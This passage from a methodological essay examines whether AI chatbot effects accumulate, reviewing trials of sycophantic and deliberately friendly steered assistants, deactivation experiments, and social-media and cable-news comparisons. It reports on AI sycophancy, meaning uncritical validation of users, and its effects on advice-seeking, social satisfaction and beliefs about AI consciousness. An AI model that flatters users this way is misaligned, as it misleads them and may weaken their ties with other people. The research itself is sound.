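| Trial A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Trial B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

In trial A, the most recent conversation may account for the whole difference. If each conversation's effect wears off within days and the next one renews it, the difference looks lasting even though nothing has accumulated. In trial B, later conversations add to the effect of earlier ones. Evidence of accumulation is a difference that widens while exposure stays the same, or a larger effect in people who had many conversations than in people who had one.

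A flat line doesn't fully rule out accumulation. In the retention model, if 70% of the shift survives each day, a week of daily nudges brings the total shift to 92% of its ceiling, more than three times the shift from one nudge. Researchers who first measure the outcome after a week would see almost no further growth, so they also need to measure it after the first conversation to detect the build-up.

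Growth in the difference between groups is harder to detect than the difference itself. With 340 people in each group, a trial has about a 74% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations in a single survey. If the difference grows from 0.10 to 0.20 between two surveys, the trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting that growth, even if people's answers correlate at 0.7 from one survey to the next.

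### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the first trial to assign sycophancy itself for several weeks. The 1,364 participants, who matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, got a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had four conversations a week for three weeks, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. They picked their topics from a list of 16, most of which involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose such topics because uncritical support could do harm, so the results may overstate the effects of sycophancy on an ordinary mix of questions.

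All three AIs ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic version was also told to support the user's views. The neutral version required two steps, because the model tends to flatter by default. The model first drafted a reply without any instruction about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any validating language. This comparison is fairer than the one in the *Science* study, which compared approval with disapproval, though people don't use either alternative at home.

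Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They still rated friends and family higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

| Outcome | Status in the plan | Difference (*d*) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI, relative to friends and family | Primary | 0.19 | Yes |
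| Feeling understood by other people | Primary | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | Primary | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Primary | 0.06 | No |
| Dissatisfaction with social interactions | Exploratory | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | Secondary or exploratory | −0.03 | No |

Only one of the four primary outcomes changed. Social satisfaction was lower in the sycophantic group (5.51) than in the neutral group (5.70), but this result is exploratory. The researchers said in advance that they would measure satisfaction, but not as a main test of their theory, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The null results have a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so small effects are still possible. Participants also rated themselves slightly higher than the specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but this difference was not significant.

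Rathje and colleagues had found that people rated themselves further above average after a single chat with a sycophantic bot. If that effect built up, twelve chats should have produced a larger one, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on self-ratings. The comparison is loose, since the single chats were about politics and the researchers compared them with chats about pets.

The shift in advice-seeking "emerged early and persisted across all three weeks", which is the pattern of trial A. The trial does not show that the shift grew with use, although the paper's abstract describes users who "became" nearly as likely to turn to the AI and its title includes "over time". The researchers also do not report that dissatisfaction grew from week to week. Because the first weekly survey came after four conversations, it is unclear whether one conversation would have been enough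 to produce the shift. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one after a single conversation, on emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and on recognising their strengths (*d* = 0.73).

One measure did pass the test. People felt more understood by their AI as the weeks went on, and the increase was faster in the sycophantic group. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase did not come from the AI getting to know them. But this is a change in how people see the AI, and there was no similar change in how understood they felt by other people.

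The researchers departed from their preregistered plan in ways that matter a little here. Besides leaving out the initial preference for AI advice and choosing a formula for *d* afterwards, they simplified their statistical models. The planned models included an individual trend over time for each person, but the published weekly models include only an individual average level. The plan allowed this if the fuller models failed to run. However, a model that ignores differences between people's trends usually makes a difference between two groups' trends look more certain than it is. Such models are therefore better suited to showing that a gap exists than that it widened.

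Ibrahim and colleagues explain the drop in satisfaction by suggesting that people compare how understood they feel by the AI and by others. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and in the researchers' analysis this smaller gap accounts for 41% of the drop. However, the researchers assigned only which AI people used, not how large the gap was. Someone who has fallen out with a friend will feel less understood by people and less satisfied with them, whichever AI they use, and this alone would link the two measures.

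Bad advice could also have contributed. The sycophantic AI's suggestions were more self-centred and less considerate of others, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow them. If the woman cancels a visit because her assistant encouraged her to, her sister may respond coldly, and the woman would then be less satisfied even if her expectations had not risen. The separate experiment in which sycophancy did not increase blame makes one version of this explanation less likely, but it covered only a single conversation and not what people did afterwards.

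### Five levels of friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared five strengths of *relationship-seeking*, which covers humour, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. At the opposite end of the scale, the AI was formal and impersonal. Testing several strengths can show how the effect depends on the strength of the behaviour, which a trial with one sycophantic and one neutral assistant can't.

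To control the strength, they used *steering*. While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained one more such list, the steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with a friendly and a detached version. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes detached ones more likely:

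steered numbers = usual numbers + λ × steering vector

The dose is the multiplier λ (lambda), which the trial set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A value of 0 leaves the model (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) unchanged. Before the trial, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily friendlier as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

Written instructions are a less reliable way to set a model's friendliness than steering, because users can override them. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while steered models moved by less than 0.25. In a long trial, people with a cold assistant may well ask it to be friendlier, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

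Steering the model to be friendlier probably also made it more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used.

The 2,028 British adults who signed up talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people using each setting. The trial also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on summaries of earlier conversations. Of those who started, 91% were still taking part at the end.

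People found the model most engaging at λ = 0.5, where they also reported the most attachment and the strongest wish for AI companionship in future. These ratings were lower at λ = 1, the friendliest setting. A trial that compared only λ = 1 with the default would therefore have underestimated the effect of a moderately friendly assistant. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was as friendly as the steered model at λ = 0.28, between the default and the peak.

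The next table combines the two friendly settings and compares them with the two detached ones. All four ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | None detected |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Grew |

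The friendly models' advantage in appeal fell by 62% between the first session and the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly models' appeal fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the detached models' appeal rose by 0.19, so both changes contributed about equally to the decline. The advantage shrank with repeated use instead of accumulating, so a company that tested both styles for a day would overestimate how much users will like the friendly one a month later. People found the two kinds of model about equally helpful throughout.

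Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*, is the only measure of attachment in the table that meets the test. It rose by 1.92 points a week on average, and by a further 0.61 points for each unit of λ. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. The survey item was "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". A person whose attachment had not changed could still feel sadder at a final parting than at the end of an earlier week, and more so if the AI was friendly. Repeating the question in a trial whose participants don't know when it will end would help to settle whether attachment grew.

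The researchers also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a combination that resembles dependence. They classified 23% of participants this way, and estimated that one additional person would show the pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly model instead of a detached one. The classification relies partly on each person's trend across only four weekly ratings of sadness, the last of which has the problem just described. The 23% is therefore not yet a count of dependent users, though it is a reason to study these people for longer.

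Participants in this trial felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the friendlier models, whereas participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more understood over time. The AIs' behaviour may explain the difference, because a model that claims to have feelings and memories could become less convincing with time, while a sycophantic one mostly talks about the user. The questions also differed, since Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every session, while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week about connection and awareness as well as understanding. Neither trial shows how feeling understood changes over time in general.

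The differences between groups widened most clearly by assigned topic. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 7.2 points more than people who discussed policy, and in the fourth week 10.1 points more. The difference in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Both increases were statistically significant, and they depended less on a last-minute change in what the questions meant, because the questions asked about comfort and use rather than parting. The AI's behaviour was balanced between these groups, so the growing differences were an effect of what people talked about.

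Memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, although participants noticed it, rating the AI's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with summaries and 33.0 without them. This is somewhat reassuring because memory can make models more sycophantic, but the result covers only a month of short conversations.

Friendly models also did not improve people's mental health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into a score for emotional health, covering mood and anxiety, and one for social health, covering loneliness and social ties. The difference between friendly and detached models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly model, but this benefit shrank as the sessions went on.

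This null result is more informative than most because the intervals are narrow. The trial rules out a quick effect large enough to matter, in either direction, but not a very slow one. For example, a daily nudge of 0.002 standard deviations with a retention of 0.99 would add up to only 0.049 in four weeks, which is within the interval for emotional health, but would approach 0.20 with continued use.

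### One session compared with a month of them

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They again assigned the level of friendliness at random. Comparing this trial with the twenty-session one can indicate whether the additional nineteen sessions added to the effect. The table gives the differences between friendly and detached models on 0–100 scales.

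| | After a month of sessions | A month after one session |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +1.3 (not significant) |

The belief score averages five questions, including whether AI has feelings and whether it is aware of its own existence. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, but a month with a friendly model moved them towards thinking it was. The friendly models also made AI in general seem more conscious, by 11 points. Participants' beliefs about AI changed without anyone arguing for the change, so these effects are closer to the slow influence of an assistant than those in most of the persuasion experiments.

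It is less certain that the effects of the nudges accumulated, because the two groups differ in more than the number of sessions. People in the long trial answered right after their last conversation, while people in the short trial answered a month after their only one. If each session shifted the belief by 4.9 points and the shift vanished within a day or two, the long trial would still show a shift of 4.9 points and the short trial nearly zero, as in the table. Repeated use would then maintain a temporary effect without adding to it. To rule this out, some participants would need to have their only session on the day the others have their last.

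The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two trials. They recruited both groups from the same pool and randomised the AI's friendliness within each trial, so differences between the volunteers are a problem only if they changed how people respond to a friendly AI. That risk seems modest, though people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may well be more receptive to them than people who sign up for a single conversation.

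Timing is less of a problem for the behavioural measure, which both groups completed right after a session. At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took some time. After a month, 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the short trial. The friendliness setting affected the choice only in the long trial, where the pattern was uneven and many participants also said goodbye to the coldest model. Averaged over settings, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to friendly models than to detached ones. Saying goodbye after a month may also be ordinary politeness, which people might show even to a human interviewer they did not particularly like.

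The evidence for accumulation is best for beliefs about AI and for wanting its company, but it would be much stronger if both groups had answered the same length of time after their last session. This matters because the trial's largest effect, on seeing the AI as a friend, had formed by the end of the first week and then did not change.

### Two versions of the same trial

Participants in both of these trials followed a fixed schedule, but those in a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI chose how long to talk, which made its results much harder to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and to have one of three types of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal), making nine combinations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on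 the AI and problematic use.

The trial's reported results changed between versions of the paper. The March version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported effects of the assigned conditions. Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the study, especially those who used the engaging voice. The October version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reported no significant effect of the conditions on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions.

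The March analysis adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, so in effect it compared people in different conditions who had talked for equally long. But the conditions had influenced how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can make an effect appear when there is none.

In an invented example, 200 people join a month-long trial and are randomly assigned to a text or voice chatbot. Half of them go through a breakup during the month, and each group happens to include 50 people who do and 50 who don't. Whichever chatbot they use, the people with a breakup end the month at 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale and the others at 3. In the text group, half of the people with a breakup use the chatbot heavily and nobody else does. In the voice group, the engaging voice makes everyone talk more, so all of the people with a breakup and half of the others become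 heavy users.

| | Text | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 25 people, average 6 | 75 people, average 5 |
| Light users | 75 people, average 4 | 25 people, average 3 |
| Everyone | Average 4.5 | Average 4.5 |

The voice group is a point less lonely among both heavy and light users. A researcher who adjusts for use would therefore conclude that the voice reduces loneliness by a point, although it has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The adjustment undoes the random assignment because people with the same level of use differ between the two groups. In this example, only people who have had a breakup use the text chatbot heavily, while the voice also leads contented people to use it heavily.

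Fang and colleagues also adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that would not help here because the breakups happened later. The adjustment can also hide a real harm, as adjusting for the number of friends could in the Character.AI survey.

Comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned, as in the last row of the table, gives the right answer, and the October result is consistent with that comparison. The October result does not prove that the adjustment produced the March findings, since other parts of an analysis can also change between versions. It also doesn't show that the conditions had no effect. With about 327 people in each of the text, neutral voice and engaging voice conditions, the trial would have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations about three times in four.

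Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The October version stresses that this use was voluntary. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but not the number of minutes, so this result is observational. In Folk and Dunn's panel, people who felt isolated used chatbots more in the following months, so distress may have preceded heavier use in this study too.

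Use was also low, at about five minutes a day on average, so it seems more likely that distress led to longer conversations than that the conversations caused most of the distress. To measure the effect of longer use, researchers would have to assign it, for instance by giving some people five minutes a day and others thirty. Kirk and colleagues assigned the strength of the AI's behaviour, and their second trial changed the number of sessions, but neither trial randomly assigned session length.

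### What to compare the AI with

Loneliness fell on average in the March version, but every group had a chatbot, so people might have become less lonely without one. For example, some may have signed up at a low point. The effect a trial measures depends on which comparison group it uses.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A neutral AI on the same schedule | The effect of the behaviour on people who use AI anyway |
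| No AI | The effect of adding AI conversations, and any extra surveys, to someone's life |
| A daily diary | The effect of getting replies, beyond that of putting one's thoughts into words |
| Another person | Whether the AI does as well as human company |

A neutral AI is the best comparison for a sycophantic one, because the groups then differ in little besides validation. But this comparison doesn't show whether either AI is good for people. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so they can't be compared with the other groups week by week. The gap of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that the sycophantic AI made people less content with their friends, that the neutral one made them more content, or both. In the first case a user should avoid flattery, while in the second she might benefit from an impartial assistant.

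A comparison with no AI better addresses the question most people ask, which is whether chatbots are good or bad for them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. Kirk and colleagues also reported null results for mental health, but they compared two styles of AI. If friendly and detached models helped equally, that comparison would have found no difference, while a control group without AI would have revealed the benefit.

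Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) used two other comparisons in a trial on loneliness, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. For two weeks, first-semester students at a Canadian university either messaged a chatbot called Sam, messaged another student or kept a daily journal. According to Metko in the newsletter BrainPost, the researchers gave Sam the qualities of an ideal supportive friend. All three groups used Discord, and those messaging Sam or another student had to send at least one meaningful message a day.

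The chatbot, Sam, did not reduce loneliness, Fortune (2026) reports. Only texting with another student had a significant effect, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The group that kept a journal makes this result easier to interpret, because it shows what happens to new students who write for a few minutes a day without getting a reply. If the trial had compared Sam only with the human partner, the result would have been that students assigned to Sam ended up lonelier than the others, and a headline could have blamed the chatbot.

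The human partners differed from Sam, the chatbot, in more than their replies. The pairs met in person at the start of the study, and each partner was a fellow student who might become a friend or at least say hello in a lecture. The trial therefore shows that two weeks of contact with a peer had an effect that a supportive chatbot did not, but it doesn't show how much of that effect came from the messages. A partner whom the students never met and could not meet later would be a closer match for the chatbot, but less realistic, since the chance of meeting is part of what makes other people good company.

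Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense "of being known by another person". But in ratings that Ibrahim and colleagues collected, users of the sycophantic AI felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives. Both may be right, because a chatbot may make people feel understood during a conversation without making them less lonely two weeks later.

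Two weeks is also a short time for an outcome like loneliness, and the trial's final result doesn't show whether the benefit of a human partner was growing. A day-by-day comparison of the groups would show this. A student who has exchanged fourteen messages with someone may only be starting a friendship, in which case the gap between the human and chatbot groups would keep widening after the study. The gap could also close if most pairs stopped writing once they were no longer required to.

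The same question arises about AI, because a fixed schedule prevents people from using an assistant more when they like it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Outside a trial, these people might come back more often and so receive more validation, but in the three-week trial everyone with an AI had twelve conversations. If sycophancy influences people partly by bringing them back, the three-week trial missed that part of its influence. Researchers could include it by randomly assigning the AI's behaviour, letting people talk as much as they like, and comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for how much anyone talked.

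## Experiments that take AI away, and unplanned changes in AI systems

A trial that gives people an AI for a few weeks needs a comparison group without one. People who don't use AI are getting harder to find as it spreads, and regular users assigned to the "no AI" group can still open ChatGPT on their phones. In a *deactivation experiment*, researchers recruit existing users and pay a randomly chosen group to stop using the service for a time. If the people who stop become less lonely than those who continue, continued use was making users lonelier than they would have been if they had stopped.

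The retention model shows how much of a slow effect this design can detect. Suppose long-standing users receive a nudge of 0.01 standard deviations a day, and half of them stop for 14 days. With a daily retention of r, the shifts at the end are

users who carry on: r¹⁴ × earlier shift + effect of 14 days of new nudges

users who stop: r¹⁴ × earlier shift

The earlier shift fades equally in both groups, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The trial measures only what two more weeks of use add, and a trial with newcomers would measure the same thing. The table compares two fading beliefs, both at their ceiling, with a settled one, which no longer fades and which new conversations no longer change.

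| | Retention 0.95 | Retention 0.99 | Settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift before the break | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift after 14 days without AI | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Effect the trial finds | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0 |

In the second column, AI has changed the user's belief five times as much as in the first, but the trial measures almost the same effect. In the third, it measures no effect. If the woman made up her mind about her sister months ago, two weeks without her assistant won't change it, however much the assistant contributed at the time. If AI's influence on a belief fades without further use, a longer break would reveal more of it. After 90 days, the measured effects in the first two columns would be 0.20 and 0.60.

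The result also depends on what people do instead of using AI. If the woman takes her complaints to a friend who always agrees with her, the trial compares two sources of validation. And because she loses the AI's sympathy as well as its help with recipes and spreadsheets, the trial can't show which loss caused the effect.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied this design to AI assistants. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and enrolled 625. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for 14 days and 319, the control group, to stop for one day. Having both groups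 give up AI makes their experiences more alike, which should reduce dropout and make the hypothesis harder to guess.

A Chrome extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. To catch people who switched to their phones, the researchers also checked each ChatGPT account for new conversations on any device. They relied on participants' own reports for use of other assistants on a phone. Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied.

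Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore provides little evidence on sympathetic replies about family quarrels. The table gives the differences between the two-week and one-day groups, in standard deviations. The first seven rows cover the two-week intervention, and the last two cover a follow-up survey two weeks later.

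| Outcome | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Social interactions per day, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |
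| Loneliness at follow-up | −0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional state at follow-up | +0.08 | No |

Emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change significantly during the intervention either. The effect on loneliness was small. A randomly chosen person who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time.

The gap in daily social interactions widened by 0.014 standard deviations a day, or about 0.2 over two weeks. The gap in time spent socialising also widened significantly, although the average gap was not significant, a distinction the paper's abstract leaves out. Widening is a sign of accumulation, but here it may only mean that people need several days to arrange to see each other. The widening is also less certain than it looks, because the models Zhao and colleagues describe, like those in the three-week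 sycophancy trial, do not account for differences between people's trends.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces the small exchanges in which people help each other. In written answers at the end, 41.5% of the two-week group described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed ones. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, but only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people instead of an AI, while 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Time away from any absorbing screen activity might have similar benefits.

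### How far to trust the effect on loneliness

The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found. The published p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045, so only estimates beyond roughly 0.09 could reach significance. If the true effect is 0.05, any significant result from such a trial will exaggerate it. The researchers also registered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. A standard correction would raise the p-value for loneliness to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

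They also departed from their plan, which was to compare the groups at the end of the intervention. Their main analysis instead uses all the surveys taken during it. An analysis of the final survey alone, weighted to correct for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. The choice of model is therefore unlikely to have created the effect, although similar estimates can differ in statistical significance.

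In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. The bonus probably contributed to this gap, because people earned $80 for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. If the controls who left were busy seeing friends, the control group would look too lonely. About 37 more controls would have finished if their completion rate had matched the two-week group's. To produce the whole difference of 0.10, these 37 would have had to become about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the controls who stayed. That is a large change for two weeks, so uneven dropout could explain part of the effect but probably not all of it.

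Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has gone without AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to people and answer accordingly. A general wish to report improvement should also have raised scores for emotional state and well-being, but those did not rise. Still, a participant who has read that AI isolates people might adjust only the answers about social connection. Participants' expectations would have less influence on records of calls and messages, or on reports from friends.

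The larger estimate at follow-up does not show that the benefit grew. It comes from a different analysis of the 442 people who answered that survey, and its margin of error, about 0.13 either way, includes the earlier figure. The two-week group also reported using AI less than the controls did (−0.43), so the follow-up does not clearly show what happens when people return to their old habits. Logs from 326 participants showed no significant difference in use, but the estimate for time spent using AI was too imprecise to show whether the reported reduction was real.

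At follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives (+0.18 each), although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects take longer to develop. Participants' pride in completing a difficult task, which also earned them a bonus, could have contributed.

OpenAI helped pay for the participants through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues report that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that the company had no role in the research. OpenAI is also unlikely to have wanted this result.

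### Account age and daily use

The break reduced loneliness more for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, by an extra 0.109 for each additional standard deviation of account age. Daily time spent with AI made no difference (0.002). The retention model predicts that account age should not matter, because the earlier shift cancels out, and that people who receive twice as many nudges a day should show twice the effect. Under that model, the result is not evidence that years of use had made people lonelier.

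Account age could matter if AI has more influence today on long-standing users than on newer ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines, so stopping changes more of their day. The pattern could also come from a reinforcing spiral, in which people whose habits have already changed receive larger nudges. Both processes are slow, but neither requires loneliness itself to have accumulated.

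Time spent on ChatGPT each day may have seemed irrelevant because it was measured poorly. Participants estimated their own use, which people tend to do badly, but they probably know roughly when they opened an account. Everyone in the trial also used it for at least 15 minutes a day, so the comparison excluded the lightest users.

The researchers did not assign account age, so early adopters may differ from later ones in age, occupation or how much they work alone. The difference between the two estimates, 0.109 and 0.002, could also be due to chance. If the estimates are roughly independent, a difference that large would occur about one time in ten even if account age and daily time mattered equally. Researchers could repeat the comparison with donated chat histories, which would show how many messages each person had sent since opening the account.

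### What happens to beliefs without Facebook

Zhao and colleagues did not measure beliefs about the world or about particular people, but researchers who study news and social media have, and their trials give some idea of what to expect if people gave up AI. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group of Facebook users give up the service for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users socialised more, reported higher well-being and knew less about the news. Their opinions on political issues became 0.10 standard deviations less polarised. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

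The effect on opinions did not reappear in a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of them $150 to give up their platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to give it up for one, so the comparison covers the last five weeks. Giving up Facebook had these effects, in standard deviations:

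| Outcome | Effect | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.098 | Yes |
| Telling true claims from misinformation | +0.042 | No |
| Hostility between party supporters | −0.031 | No |
| Polarisation on issues | Within ±0.04 | No |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | Within ±0.04 | No |
| Political participation, mostly online | −0.167 | Yes |

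The researchers suggest that leaving Facebook changed little because people saw so much political content elsewhere during a presidential election. Their survey asked about different issues than in 2018. The earlier trial, with about 2,900 participants, may also have overestimated the effect.

The loss of news knowledge is about a fifth of the gap between college graduates and other participants. The questions covered events that took place during the break, such as Amy Coney Barrett's appointment to the Supreme Court, so people without Facebook had missed new information rather than forgotten something they once knew. Under the retention model, a deactivation experiment measures the effect of this missed information. It doesn't show how years on Facebook had already affected anyone's opinions.

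The estimated effect on hostility between party supporters, −0.031, is uncertain. Even if it is exactly right, Facebook's total effect on a long-standing user depends on daily retention. It would be about 0.04 if retention is 0.95 and about 0.10 if retention is 0.99. The larger effect would equal roughly five years of the rise in hostility that economists have measured since 1978. Allcott and colleagues therefore conclude that any contribution to polarisation is either small or builds up over more than five weeks. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the lead researchers, also acknowledged in an article by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that the platforms might have polarised people in the past.

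The trial handled dropout better than the AI trial did. Among the people who stopped using Facebook for six weeks, 91% completed the final survey, compared with 89% of the controls. Meta, which owns both platforms, supplied usage records, and the researchers obtained voting records, so they could compare some outcomes even for people who never answered that survey. Including those people barely changed the results. A trial of AI could use logs to measure how much people who drop out use AI, but not how lonely they are.

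### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Researchers can also replace a source of information with one that has a different slant, instead of removing it. For *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, and offered about 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020. To check that people were watching, the researchers quizzed them about the programmes, as they explained to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. On average, participants answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

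Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, after previously watching about 14 hours of Fox. The researchers did not tell them to stop watching Fox, and Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, notes that some recorded it for later. The trial therefore tested a mix of the two channels, and a complete switch might have had larger effects.

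Some beliefs changed considerably. Taylor (2022) reports in *Over 700 Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN* that the paid group was 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long COVID, and 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won the election. Their trust in Fox to report it if Donald Trump did something bad was 0.20 standard deviations lower. Ratings of Trump fell by 3 points, but the researchers found no effect on voting. Attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

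This pattern suggests that a month of different news changes beliefs about current events more easily than long-standing attitudes. The AI equivalent would be a user who learns from an impartial assistant that her sister visited their father three times last week but still thinks her sister is selfish.

Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and the changes in their opinions had faded. Broockman and Kalla argue that a favourite channel constantly replenishes its viewers' beliefs. In the retention model, viewers may be near a ceiling and stay there only if they keep watching. But the researchers can't tell how much of the change would have faded on its own, because most participants were hearing Fox's arguments for their old opinions again. A washout period in which participants watched neither channel would separate forgetting from renewed persuasion.

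To study sycophancy, researchers could recruit people who already use a flattering assistant and switch a random half of them to an impartial one. This design would suit the research better than complete deactivation because everyone would keep the practical benefits of AI, and any difference between the groups would come from the behaviour that the researchers changed.

### Less agreement in the Facebook feed

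Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, came close to this by changing what people saw on a service they kept using. For three months around the 2020 election, they ranked posts lower in the feed if they came from sources that shared the user's political leaning. These posts made up 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. Across 23,377 users, they found no measurable change in eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

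This is evidence against a strong and rapid effect of political echo chambers, but it does not rule out an effect as large as the reduction in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. The change in political content was also small. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so a reduction of 17.5 percentage points in like-minded sources might replace little more than one political post in every hundred posts. Most of the replacements came from neutral sources rather than political opponents. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, not only political ones, because even a friend's holiday photos can strengthen political identity, but such photos are a weaker kind of exposure than an argument. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a related trial that removed political advertisements for six weeks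 and also found no detectable effect on polarisation or knowledge.

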